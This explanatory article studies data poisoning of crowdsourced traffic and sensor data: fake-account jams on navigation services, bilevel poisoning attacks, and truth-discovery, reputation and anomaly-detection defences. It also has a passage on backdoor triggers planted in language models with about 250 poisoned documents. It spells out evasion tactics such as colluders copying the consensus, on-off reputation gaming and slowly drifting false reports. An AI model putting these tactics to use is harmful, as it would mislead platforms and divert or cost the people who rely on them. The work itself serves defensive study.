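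They began by trying to divert a single driver. On roads with no honest users, one false contributor could do this if it moved slowly enough. On a busier route, they needed four false contributors to divert the driver from one stretch of road, six for two stretches and 12 for all three. The number of false contributors mattered only when there were honest reports to outweigh, as in the formula inferred for Waze.

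For attacks on many drivers, the team looked for roads that carry a large share of the city's shortest routes. The standard measure is betweenness centrality:

c(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

For each start s and destination t, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between them, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through point v. The sum over all pairs is high for a bridge or a main link between districts. A city could use the same measure to decide which roads most need an independent check.

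Söderhäll and colleagues ran 54 attacks, covering every combination of six sets of roads, three durations and three times of day. Drivers who changed route to avoid a false jam took 20% longer on average over the part of the journey that changed. If that part of a 30-minute trip normally takes ten minutes, the driver loses about two minutes, or 7% of the whole trip. Drivers who stayed on the targeted roads showed no clear change in travel time.

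The false contributors made up only about 3% of the service's users, but 76% of the users on the targeted roads during the attacks. This small share was enough because an attacker needs a majority only on the roads with the false jam. A platform that monitored only the city-wide share of suspicious accounts could miss such an attack.

The delays also depended on where and when the attack took place. They were more consistent when the attack covered several of the main routes between two parts of the city than when it covered neighbouring stretches of one route, where drivers could easily find detours. During the morning rush, most of the affected drivers changed route, but they generally lost less time than in the afternoon or evening. In a few attacks, the diverted drivers lost less time to slow traffic than before.

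The simulation also supports the earlier suggestion that a false jam drives away the phones that could correct it. In one hour-long evening attack, 302 fewer honest users entered the most avoided road. Söderhäll and colleagues point out that an attacker could then sustain the false jam with fewer false contributors, but they did not test how few. A real service that also used historical speeds or filtered its data would probably be harder to mislead than the simulated one.

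### Malicious use and the services' defences

Tavori and colleagues list the 2014, 2016 and 2020 cases as the real-world demonstrations of such attacks. Researchers or an artist staged all three, and none was meant to harm a city or make money. But a malicious false jam might never become public, because drivers who take an unnecessary detour have no reason to suspect one, and only the platform holds the accounts and readings that could prove it.

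Ben Sinai and colleagues suggest that someone might file false reports to clear traffic from their own route, or to keep drivers away from a toll road or a competitor's business. Residents may want through traffic off their street, and *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (2023) cites a 2016 article about residents fighting off traffic from Waze. Such stories do not by themselves show that false reports diverted anyone. At the Technion, a jam report entered by hand had no effect on routing, so residents who only entered reports by hand might not have changed the routes Waze recommended, though they might have discouraged some drivers who saw the warnings.

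The evidence of cheating for money is better in other location services. Wang and colleagues point to "ghost drivers" on Uber, who generated fake rides to earn bonuses.

Little is public about how traffic services filter their data. Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had adopted a method for preventing or detecting Sybil identities. This may be partly because companies don't want to tell attackers what they check. Waze's text-message requirement does make false accounts more expensive. Sboing, a navigation service with a published design, discards readings that lie far from the others, but Söderhäll and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat this filter by submitting enough false readings to form their own cluster. Tavori and colleagues propose checking phone data against street cameras, which an attacker can't influence by creating more accounts.

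### Did the false data reach a trained model?

Raponi and colleagues call this kind of attack "road traffic poisoning", but the live experiments showed only that false data can change the traffic conditions a service currently reports. The false jams on Waze disappeared within about half an hour of the last false reading, and the researchers did not test whether any model had learned something wrong.

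The campus experiment came closest to poisoning. Its fake drivers apparently had to raise Waze's estimate of normal speed before their slow driving counted as a jam, so earlier false data changed how the service classified later data. But Ben Sinai and colleagues did not check whether the changed estimate outlasted the experiment. It may have been a running average over a short period, which involves no training.

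None of these cases shows that false crowd data corrupted a city's trained model. To show that, someone would have to find an error that persisted in the forecasts after the false readings had left the live estimate, then trace it to those readings in the training data. An outsider could find such an error by comparing forecasts for the same road over several weeks, but would need the platform's cooperation to trace it.

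## How much can a few false contributors change a trained model?

Suppose 100,000 phones report speeds across a city and one attacker controls 20 of them, or 0.02%. Five real phones are moving along a side street at 40 km/h. The attacker makes all 20 phones report that they are on the same street, moving at 5 km/h, and the street's mean reported speed falls from 40 to 12 km/h.

False reports change a trained model less than they change a live estimate. If the model learns the street's normal speed from 60 Monday mornings, and six of them have the false value, the learned average falls only from 40 to 37.2 km/h. On a 500-metre street, the error in the live speed adds 105 seconds to the estimated travel time, while the error in the learned speed adds about three seconds.

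Three quantities multiplied together give the fall in the learned speed:

fraction of mornings affected × false share of phones on the street × gap between real and false speeds

= 0.1 × 0.8 × 35 km/h = 2.8 km/h

As in the Ingolstadt simulation, the attacker's share on the street matters more than their share of the whole city. For a trained model, the length of the attack also matters. The table gives the learned speed when the same 20 false phones appear on streets with different amounts of real traffic.

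| Real phones on the street | 1 false morning in 60 | 6 in 60 | 30 in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.5 km/h | 37.2 km/h | 26.0 km/h |
| 50 | 39.8 km/h | 39.0 km/h | 35.0 km/h |
| 500 | 40.0 km/h | 39.9 km/h | 39.3 km/h |

The result also depends on how the platform combines its readings. If it pooled every reading from all 60 mornings on the quietest street, the 120 false readings would lower the average to 30 km/h, despite the 300 real ones. Averaging each morning first limits the attacker to six of the 60 daily values, however many phones they invent. Those six would not affect a median taken across the mornings. But taking the median of the phones within each morning would be slightly worse than taking the mean, because false phones are the majority on those six mornings.

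### The attacker chooses data, then the platform trains

Researchers usually write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. For an attacker who can only add records, the problem looks like this:

choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to minimise A(θ̂)

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ, z) over every record z in D ∪ P

- D is the set of honest records, and P is the set of false ones.
- k is the attacker's budget, the largest number of false records they can submit.
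- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and θ̂ for their values after training.
- ℓ(θ, z) is the loss, which measures how badly a model with settings θ fits the record z.
- A is the attacker's objective, which is small when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

The platform solves the inner problem by training on all its data, because it can't tell the honest data D from the poisoned data P. The attacker has to choose P before training and predict how it will change the model.

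In the pooled version of the side street, D holds 300 readings and P holds 120. The model is a single speed θ, and if the loss is (θ − z)², the best θ is the mean of all 420 readings, 30 km/h. If the attacker wanted the platform to learn a speed of exactly 30 km/h, A would be |θ̂ − 30|, which is zero here.

*Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also covers how the attacker reaches the data and how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and its data completely, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker knows neither. The paper's simplest example is a line fitted to two traffic measurements. The attacker intercepts a wireless channel and shifts one measurement, within a limited range, to flatten the line as much as possible. This attacker alters an existing record instead of adding one, so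 the budget limits the size of the change.

The choice of A separates three kinds of attack. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general by pushing its trained settings as far as possible from the values honest data would produce. A targeted attack causes a particular mistake, such as a false rush hour on one street. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, leaves the model working normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. Wang and Liu (2025) note in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* that such a model can look reliable under normal conditions, though their experiments fed false inputs to a model that was already trained.

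A targeted error is the most obvious threat to a traffic service, because someone who wants fewer cars on their street gains nothing from bad forecasts elsewhere. Causing one also takes the least data. Attackers can also choose specific targets on platforms that don't train a forecasting model. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes false workers who distort the combined values of selected items.

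### Four altered points and a convergence proof

The targeted formula given earlier, which minimises |S(x) − y*|, comes from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, the same transport researchers. They used it to attack a model that detects when a driver is about to change lanes.

Transport models are hard to attack with standard methods because they often contain constraints. For example, a model that predicts the queue at a traffic light may require the green phase to stay between a minimum and a maximum length. When training reaches such a limit, the model's response to a change in the data can have a kink, like the graph of |x| at zero. A kink has no single slope, so methods that follow the slope may stall. Wang and colleagues use the semi-derivative, the slope in one chosen direction, which still exists at a kink. The attacker makes a small change to the data point with the most influence,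 retrains the model, and repeats.

The attacked model was a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a straight line, here using a vehicle's sideways speed and the gap to the vehicle in front. The training data came from a research dataset of vehicle movements on the US-101 highway, recorded every tenth of a second. Before the attack, the classifier had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.93, and it gave the gap nearly twice as much weight as the sideways speed. The attacker wanted the classifier to weight the two equally. Slight changes to four data points achieved this, while the slope-following attack stopped early.

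A few points were probably enough because the model is a support vector machine. Only the records on or near its dividing line determine where the line goes, so a few well-chosen changes can turn it. An average has no such sensitive points, since changing one of the 60 mornings moves it by exactly one-sixtieth of that change. Equal weights are not harmful in themselves, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the altered classifier, so the experiment shows control over the model's settings but not how many lane changes it would then miss.

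They also prove that their method converges. After every step, the remaining distance to the target is at most 1 − σ/L times what it was. If σ/L were 0.1, less than a tenth of the distance would remain after 22 steps. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each data set produces one trained model, and that model changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the data. This property is called Lipschitz continuity.
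- Some permitted data set would produce the target model.
- The permitted data sets form a closed and bounded collection.
- The attacker's objective is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least σ in every direction. L is an upper limit on the curvature.

The last assumption, strong convexity, is stricter than it looks because a strongly convex objective has only one best data set. Wang and colleagues consider it met when the attacker uses the usual squared distance, but the side street is a counterexample. Six mornings at 12 km/h and 12 mornings at 26 km/h both produce a learned average of 37.2 km/h, so an attacker aiming for that average has more than one best data set. The proof therefore doesn't cover even a simple average, although an attacker can lower one without a sophisticated algorithm.

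The proof also does not cover neural networks, because training them can end in many different solutions. Wang and colleagues leave them to future work. The forecasting system that Google and DeepMind described in 2020 is a neural network, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Lower accuracy, and accuracy that hides the damage

An attacker can do harm without access to the model. In *Poisoning Attack Anticipation in Mobile Crowdsensing*, Prud'Homme and Kantarci (2021) simulated such a black-box attack on a crowdsensing platform that uses trained classifiers to make decisions. The attack reduced the accuracy of those decisions by 18–22%. The attacker used a self-organising map, a small neural network whose units compete to represent each record, so that similar records end up near one another.

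Nasser and colleagues describe the targets as classifiers that recognise human activity. Consistent with this, the reference list of *Poisoning Attack Anticipation in Mobile Crowdsensing* includes a dataset collected from smartphones and smartwatches. A city could use such classifiers to estimate how many people walk or cycle. This study is therefore the closest of the three to crowdsensed city data, but the attack took place in an experiment, not on a live service. The loss also depends on the classifier, as some of those tested held up well as the number of poisoned samples increased. The 18–22% figure therefore should not be used to predict the damage that a given number of false contributors would do elsewhere.

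A fall of that size should be easy to notice, but a targeted attack may leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Dahme (2025) found this in *Poisoned Acoustics* with a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. The recordings came from fixed microphones at junctions in Melbourne, not from the public. They included about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, and the attacker in the experiment could edit the labels in the training files.

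Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars without changing the audio. Over three training runs, the model then classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The 48 labels were only 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the 182 or so trucks in the training set, which repeats the lesson of the side street. Trucks were also too rare to affect the overall score much. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test cases, then even a complete failure on that class can lower accuracy by at most β:

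loss of accuracy ≤ β

For trucks, β is about 3%. A single side street is a far smaller fraction of a city's roads, so a platform that monitors only its citywide forecasting error would almost certainly miss an attack there. Dahme recommends checking accuracy for each class separately. A traffic platform could do the same for each street, although on a quiet street it may have no reliable measurement to check the forecast against.

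The experiment has some weaknesses. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips, so a program that always answered "car" would have been nearly as accurate as the clean model. According to Dahme, the clean model almost never mistook a truck for a car. If so, losing 96% of the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Variation between training runs may have hidden the loss, as Dahme suggests, but three runs are too few to be sure. The results also list 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, more than the training set contained. The claim that rare classes are easy to attack unnoticed still holds, because they contribute little to overall accuracy, but the 95.7% figure depends on these results and needs an independent repeat.

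Dahme also tried to plant a hidden trigger by adding a small white square to the images of sound that the model used as input. The poisoned model misclassified 94.87% of trucks with the square and the same percentage without it. The square made no difference because the false labels had already caused the model to misclassify nearly all trucks.

### Does the count or the share of false data matter?

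The effect of false data on an average depends on the share of the data that is false. On the side street, an attacker would need 60 false mornings in a record of 600 to match the effect of six in 60.

A result in Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, extends this beyond averages. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training data is false, that the loss varies smoothly, and that training on honest data has one clear optimum, θ₀. For small ε, the trained settings shift by approximately

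θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

g measures how strongly the false data pull the settings away from θ₀, compared with the honest data. H measures how sharply the loss on honest data rises as the settings move, so a larger H means a smaller shift. The shift is proportional to the share ε, and the added error on honest data is proportional to ε². On the side street, doubling the false mornings from 6 to 12 doubles the shift, from 2.8 to 5.6 km/h, and quadruples the added squared error, from 7.84 to 31.36.

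Large language models did not follow this rule exactly. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted, and tested both on clean text. Untargeted damage grew as a fractional power of ε, the share of corrupted text, and the exponent changed with model size and training length.

To explain such powers, they analyse a simpler model that happens to resemble a road network. Each record affects only one of many parameters, much as a phone reading belongs to one road segment. A few extreme records carry much of the information, and the trainer clips them to limit the influence of false data. The probability of a record larger than t falls as t^(−q). The added error grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when each parameter has only a few records, and as ε^(2−2/q) when records are plentiful.

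With q = 4, removing 90% of the false data would eliminate about 97% of the added error where records are plentiful, but only about 78% where they are scarce. If traffic data behaved similarly, partial filtering would protect quiet streets less well than busy ones. However, Halder and colleagues did not study traffic. The false records in their model also fall on parameters at random, whereas an attacker with 20 phones would put all the phones on one street.

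The evidence on hidden triggers suggests the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models read proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

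The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, but had about the same effect on both. The effect therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger, which switched the model from English to German.

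This result may not carry over to local averages. Clean documents almost never include the trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model to follow it with anything else, and adding more of them barely changes the model's response to it. On the side street, every honest reading contradicts the false speed, so more honest readings bring the average closer to the true speed. The near-constant count can also be seen as a case of a high local share, because poisoned documents make up nearly all of the documents that contain the trigger.

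| Case | False data | Share of the whole | Share of the relevant part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street (illustration) | 20 phones | 0.02% of phones in the city | 80% of phones on the street | Live mean falls from 40 to 12 km/h |
| Street audio, Dahme | 48 labels | 0.5% of clips | About 26% of trucks in training | 95.7% of test trucks classed as cars |
| 13-billion-parameter language model, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Nearly all text with the trigger | Gibberish after the trigger |

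Local share can't be the whole explanation, since 100 documents would also have made up nearly all the text containing the trigger, and they were not enough. A model apparently needs a minimum number of examples to learn a new response. Dahme's experiment doesn't separate the effect of count from that of share, because the number of trucks was the same throughout. A useful test would keep 48 false labels and add several hundred genuine trucks.

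A traffic model that learns separate patterns for rare conditions might behave more like the language models. If it treats snowy Monday mornings as a special case and has seen only three of them, a few false readings on the fourth could teach it a wrong pattern that data from ordinary Mondays would not correct. This is speculation, but it is a reason for platforms to closely check forecasts for unusual conditions as well as those for quiet streets.

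### Attacks that a resident could not carry out

Several of these results depend on powers that an ordinary contributor doesn't have. The 2025 lane-change attack was white-box, and the attacker could retrain the model after each small change. Someone with a phone doesn't know which readings the platform has kept, how it weighted them, or when it will next train the model. They would also have to submit false readings before most of the honest data existed.

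Some attacks require altering other people's records, which is a bigger obstacle for a false contributor. The lane-change attack adjusts existing measurements, and Dahme's attacker edits stored labels. In the simulation by Nasser and colleagues, someone inside a crowdsensing company replaces part of the stored history of selected workers. The platform then wrongly predicts that those workers will not complete their tasks, so it gives them less work and they earn less. An employee, a labelling contractor or an intruder could make such changes. Contributors can only add records, unless the platform also asks the public to label recordings, in which case they could submit false labels.

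The experiments also assume that false data go straight into training. Zheng and Li (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, argue that attacker models should suit the application, which in their paper is forecasting demand on mobile networks. In a city, a suitable model would include the filtering, averaging over time and removal of old data that take place before training. It should also include an attacker who has many false identities and is willing to spend weeks on the attack.

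The common assumption that an attacker can make only small changes to the data underestimates the attacker. The 2025 formula sets a limit, δ, to keep the change inconspicuous, which makes sense where the platform has a trustworthy original for comparison. On a side street with five real phones, the platform may be unable to tell whether a reported speed of 12 km/h is false or the result of a delivery van blocking the road, so the attacker can make a much larger change than the formula allows.

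## Can false contributors be found by comparing people's reports?

A platform with no sensors of its own on a street can still compare its contributors' reports. This exposes people who are often wrong and lone attackers who tell large lies. It is much less effective against several accounts that agree on a modest lie and otherwise report honestly.

The simplest comparison is to take the median of all reports on the same place at the same time, but this counts careless and careful contributors equally. More elaborate methods also use what each contributor has reported elsewhere or earlier.

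### Weighting contributors by agreement

Truth discovery gives more weight to contributors who seem reliable. Minghong Fang and colleagues explain a widely used version, CRH ("conflict resolution on heterogeneous data"), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. CRH starts by giving everyone the same weight, then alternates between two steps until the results settle.

The first step estimates the value at each place i as a weighted mean of the reports:

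x*ᵢ = Σ wᵤ xᵤᵢ / Σ wᵤ

Here xᵤᵢ is what contributor u reported at place i, and wᵤ is that contributor's weight. The second step updates the weights:

wᵤ = log(E / Eᵤ)

Eᵤ is the contributor's error, the sum of the squared differences between their reports and the current estimates. E is the total of everyone's errors. A contributor with half the error of another gets a weight larger by log 2, or about 0.69.

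Each contributor helps to produce the estimate that CRH judges them against, so the weight really measures agreement.

Suppose ten people carry air sensors past the same ten places. Eight are honest, but their cheap sensors give each a total squared error of 40 over the ten places. Their errors cancel out at each place, so the average of their reports is correct. The other two collude: they both copy that average at nine places and report 5 units too high at the tenth.

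CRH starts from the plain mean, which at the tenth place is too high by 2 × 5 / 10 = 1.0 unit. Measured against this estimate, each colluder has an error of (5 − 1)² = 16, while an honest contributor has an error of about 41 (for simplicity, all eight have the same weight here). CRH therefore treats the colluders as more reliable and gives them more weight. This moves the estimate towards their value, which reduces their error further.

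| Round | Honest error | Colluder's error | Honest weight | Colluder's weight | Error in the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 2.17 | 3.11 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 13.6 | 2.16 | 3.28 | 1.38 |
| Final | 41.9 | 13.0 | 2.15 | 3.32 | 1.39 |

CRH ends up about 1.4 units too high, which is worse than the plain mean. The colluders reported honestly at nine places, so CRH gave their false reports at the tenth more weight.

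CRH does better when the colluders are greedier, as the next table shows.

| What the two colluders do | Error of the plain mean at the tenth place | Error of CRH at the tenth place |
|---|---|---|
| Report 5 too high at one place | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Report 5 too high at all ten places | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Report 50 too high at one place | 10.0 | 1.9 |

So CRH is a strong defence against large or constant lies, but it slightly amplifies small, rare ones. In this example, colluders who add 5 units gain weight if they do it at one or two places and lose weight if they do it at three or more. A lie at a single place raises their weight only if it is no more than about 8 units. That limit depends on the honest contributors' accuracy. If better sensors reduced their total errors from 40 to 10, even a 5-unit lie at one place would lower the colluders' weight. Comparing reports therefore protects a network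 of accurate sensors better than one of cheap sensors.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds up a contributor's errors without dividing by the number of reports. The colluders would therefore have earned the same weight without reporting on the other nine places. If the formula divided by the number of reports, an account that reported only the false value would shift CRH's result much less, and the colluders would have to report honestly on other places to gain their advantage.

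Copying the consensus isn't difficult. The colluders don't need to see anyone else's reports if the platform publishes its estimates on a map.

### Attacks designed around the weights

*Towards data poisoning attacks in crowd sensing systems*, by Miao and colleagues, studies targeted and untargeted attacks on truth discovery. Their method automatically chooses reports that do the most damage while making the malicious contributors look normal. They acknowledge that truth discovery resists poisoning to some extent because it takes contributors' reliability into account, but their attacks performed well in experiments on a real crowdsensing system.

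Fang and colleagues studied numerical reports. Their attacker can add false contributors but can't alter honest data. Every false value must lie between the lowest and highest honest values for the same item, so an outlier filter would remove none of them.

The attack has the same two-level form as other poisoning attacks. The attacker's program runs truth discovery with an initial set of false values, moves each value slightly in the direction that increases the error while keeping it within the honest range, and runs truth discovery again. A false value has more effect when its sender has more weight, so the program also adjusts the values to protect the senders' weights. On items where it has little chance of causing an error, it makes the false contributors agree with the majority. The two colluders used the same tactic with their air sensors, but here the program determines which items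 to report honestly.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets:

- a synthetic set, with 500 contributors and 4,000 items;
- Emotion, in which 38 people rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100;
- Weather, with temperature forecasts for 88 US cities from 152 sources.

None of these came from residents' phones. The weather data are closest to a city's concerns, but they are forecasts from online services.

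The optimised attack beat two simpler ones. In the first, false contributors reported random values within the honest range, which raised the error only slightly. In the second, they all reported the highest honest value. When a fifth of the contributors were malicious, the optimised attack left them with higher weights than honest contributors. It also worked against another method, the Gaussian truth model, which estimates how widely each contributor's errors vary.

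The most striking result from Fang and colleagues is an error of 93.69 on the Emotion data when 10% of the contributors were malicious. They used squared distances throughout, so the typical shift was the square root of 93.69, or about 9.7 points. That is just under 5% of the 200-point scale.

A rough calculation supports this reading. Each text had ten honest ratings, so with 10% malicious contributors the experiment's rules allowed only one false rating per text. If all eleven ratings had equal weight, the false one could move the mean by at most 200/11, or about 18 points. To move the mean by 94 points, the false contributor would have needed a much larger weight than the others. Even so, a shift of 9.7 points from a single false rating that looks normal is considerable.

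These figures assume an attacker who sees every honest report and knows the platform's method. Fang and colleagues argue that this is realistic where the data are public, as they are for many weather stations. Traffic services don't publish individual readings, so their second test is more realistic for a city. The attacker in this test still knew the method but saw only some of the honest reports on the targeted items. To estimate what the platform would have concluded without the attack, the attacker repeatedly drew random samples from the visible reports and averaged the results. The attack did more damage the more of the data the attacker could see, but it usually beat the simpler attacks even with partial knowledge.

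An attacker who sees little might also learn by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) approach this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring a reward. On a public map, the reward could be a visible change in the targeted estimate. A platform could slow this learning by delaying the effect of new accounts, but honest newcomers would also have to wait.

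### Two defences against colluders

Fang and colleagues' first proposed defence combines CRH's weights with a median. For each item, the platform sorts the contributors by the value they reported and divides them into a few groups. It takes the weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages as its estimate. Colluders who report the same high value end up in the top group, and the median does not depend on how high that group's average is.

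Suppose that four of the eight honest reports at the tenth place are too high by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 units, and the other four are too low by the same amounts. With five groups of two, the colluders fill the top group, and the middle group contains the reports that are 0.5 and 1.5 too high. The estimate is about 1.0 too high, compared with 1.4 for ordinary CRH. The error would stay at 1.0 even if the colluders reported 50 units too high. They still cause some error because filling the top group changes which honest reports are in the middle one.

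The second defence tries to remove the attackers. For each contributor, the platform works out how much its estimates would change without that person:

influence of u = (1/nᵤ) Σ (estimate with everyone − estimate without u)²

The sum is over all items, and nᵤ is the number of items the contributor reported on. The platform then removes the most influential contributors and runs CRH on the rest. It must know that an attack is under way and how many contributors are malicious, but it doesn't need to know which items they are targeting. A real platform would rarely know how many contributors are malicious.

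Both defences reduced the errors in the experiments, and removing contributors worked better than the grouped median. Fang and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because only the removal method was given the number of attackers. With the grouped median, the squared error on the Weather data was still 14.57 when 30% of contributors were malicious, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees.

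These results may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker optimised the false data against CRH or the Gaussian truth model rather than the defence in use. An attacker who expected a grouped median might try to shift the middle groups instead of the top one.

Measuring influence one person at a time can also miss people who work together. If the platform removes one of the two colluders from the air-quality example, the other still keeps the estimate high, whereas an honest contributor's noisy readings affect the estimates at all ten places. Removing a colluder changes the CRH estimates by about as much as removing a typical honest contributor (a total squared change of roughly 0.4 in both cases), so the defence could easily remove the wrong people. It would work better against colluders who lied at more places.

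### Reputation over time

A reputation system scores each contributor on their record of past reports, and the platform can rely more on contributors with high scores. Huang, Kanhere and Hu (2010), in *Are you contributing trustworthy data?*, made an early case for using such scores in participatory sensing.

Platforms can also use the same score to set rewards. *Credibility on Crowdsensing Data Acquisition* (da Silva Neto, Gomes and Soares, 2019), a review of 177 studies, found many reward schemes that take reputation into account, and notes that platforms can also use reputation to assign tasks. A wrong score can therefore reduce an honest person's earnings as well as their influence.

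The obvious way to exploit a reputation system is to behave well until the score is high and then lie. Researchers call it an on–off attack when the contributor alternates between the two. The usual answer is to make reputation slow to gain and quick to lose. Suppose each report that the platform accepts adds r to a score, and each one that it judges false subtracts p. A contributor who sends h honest reports between lies breaks even when

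h = p / r

If the penalty is ten times the reward, an account can lie once after every ten honest reports and keep its score indefinitely, as long as the temporary dip stays above the platform's limit. One account doing this would have little effect on a busy road, but an attacker with 110 accounts could rotate them so that ten were lying at any time. With a harsher penalty, the attacker would need more accounts to keep ten lying, but honest people would also lose more for a faulty sensor or a chance disagreement with other contributors.

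An attacker can also abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another. A platform can prevent this by giving new accounts a score of zero, but then it learns little from a visitor who drives through the city once.

Reputation also requires the platform to recognise the same contributor from one day to the next. Riahi, Rahman and Aberer (2017) point out that anonymity makes it harder to build an effective trust system, because the system has to identify both reliable and unreliable contributors. They suggest a platform could offer people incentives to give up some privacy. Traffic data may already be anonymous, and Apple says its own are. A service that keeps no lasting identifier can compare the reports on a street at one moment but can't build a record for each phone.

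### A reputation system from 2025

*RCoD* (2025) presents a reputation system for air-quality readings that aims to catch contributors who turn dishonest. In its plausible example of an attack, a business could hold a sensor beside a burning cigarette in a competitor's area to keep tourists away.

The system first needs a group of people to trust. It compares all the contributors' early reports and selects the half that differ least from the others. The average of their reports then serves as the truth. For each later report, the system measures its distance from that average and rescales it, so that the closest report in the round gets d = 0 and the furthest gets d = 1. The report's score is

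score = e^(−d)

This gives a score between about 0.37 and 1. If the score is above a threshold and the contributor reports regularly, their reputation rises, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it falls by a larger amount. The system updates its trusted group as reputations change. It also considers other evidence about each report, such as whether it was prompt, how close the contributor was to the place, and whether contributors with higher reputations agree with it. When readings are missing or wrong, the system estimates them from the trusted contributors' data.

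Because of the rescaling, the furthest report in every round gets the lowest possible score, even if everyone is honest and the difference is tiny. An honest contributor whose sensor always reads slightly high could therefore lose reputation.

The researchers tested RCoD on readings that 149 taxis collected in Beijing over seven days. They simulated attacks by changing some of the readings by 25% to 75%. In the on–off attack, the malicious taxis built up a perfect reputation before they started sending false readings. The error in RCoD's estimates jumped at first, but the system then detected the change and removed the taxis from the trusted group. Their reputations recovered slowly after the false readings stopped. Over the week, the average error was 63% lower than with an earlier reputation system by Huang's group and 48% lower than with another system, RSEP. RCoD still missed about 30%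 of the malicious contributors in this test.

The method still worked when most contributors were malicious and lied all the time. With 85 malicious contributors out of 145, it classified 74% of the participants correctly. With 88, it failed, recognising only 19 of the 57 honest contributors.

This tolerance of up to about 60% depends on the malicious contributors not cooperating. Each simulated attacker distorted its own readings separately, so the false values were scattered while the honest ones agreed. If one person controls all the false accounts, those accounts can all report the same value, and the largest group in agreement may be the false one. The RCoD researchers acknowledge that collusion can break the system and leave it to future work. They also assume that attackers have no time to learn the system's settings by trial and error.

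So RCoD is a promising check on careless contributors and on individuals who lie for their own reasons. It offers much less protection against Sybil identities, because one person controls all the accounts and can easily coordinate their reports. Evidence that accounts belong to different people has to come from outside the readings, such as from the encounter records proposed for Waze.

### When a real event looks like an attack

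Anomaly detection flags reports that don't fit the usual pattern. A city can use it without knowing in advance what an attack looks like, which is useful if it has no labelled examples of false data. But true reports of unusual events, such as a burst water main or a sudden road closure, can also be flagged.

*Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT* (Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues, 2018) tested one common design. A clustering program sorts reports into two groups by similarity, and the system labels one group honest and the other false. A faster program, called a classifier, learns from these labels and classifies new reports as honest or false as they arrive. If the new reports conflict too much with the system's current picture, the system runs the clustering again and retrains the classifier.

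In the simulation of 250 drivers, honest drivers' speeds averaged 16 units. The false contributors colluded by drawing their speeds from a shared distribution with a different average. Each report contained a series of measurements rather than a single number, which gave the program more to compare. When the two averages differed by more than 15%, the clustering separated the groups almost perfectly, even when 45% of the contributors were colluding. As the averages came closer together, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

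Attackers who stay this close to the honest values can't do much immediate harm. If 40% of the contributors report speeds that are 15% too high, a plain average rises by only 6%. Sammarco, Campista and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real devices in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Collaboration in Data-Driven Networking*. They asked whether a participant could send forged recordings of Wi-Fi traffic to a service that uses such recordings to decide where to add equipment. Someone who wanted better coverage could make the local network appear to lose data, and someone who wanted to disrupt the service could make a poor network look excellent.

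Their method compares which pairs of devices appear in each recording and how completely it captured their exchanges. In three real settings, one of them outdoors, it consistently detected the forgeries that would have had serious effects, and those it missed made almost no difference. But each participant could submit only one recording, and there was only one attacker. Wi-Fi recordings are also unusually easy to compare because several devices receive the same transmissions, whereas two phones that pass down a street ten minutes apart share no such detail.

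The limit on harm may not last if the attackers are patient. Banerjee and colleagues describe a drifting attack, in which a false contributor starts near the true value and moves away in small steps:

false report at step τ = min(true value + τδ + noise, T)

δ is the size of each step, and T is the value that the attacker wants the platform to believe. If the true temperature is 21 °C and δ is 0.1, it takes about 50 reports to reach 26 °C, and no single step looks suspicious.

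Natural conditions also drift. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a temperature that falls from 30 degrees by day to 16 at night. A system that never updates its baseline would reject honest reports every evening, but one that updates too often may accept the attackers' latest values as normal and train its next classifier on them. The platform's operators have to choose how much conflict should trigger retraining, and Banerjee and colleagues leave the best setting as an open problem. An attacker's values are unlikely to drift at exactly the natural rate, which might help, but operators can detect the difference only if they know that rate.

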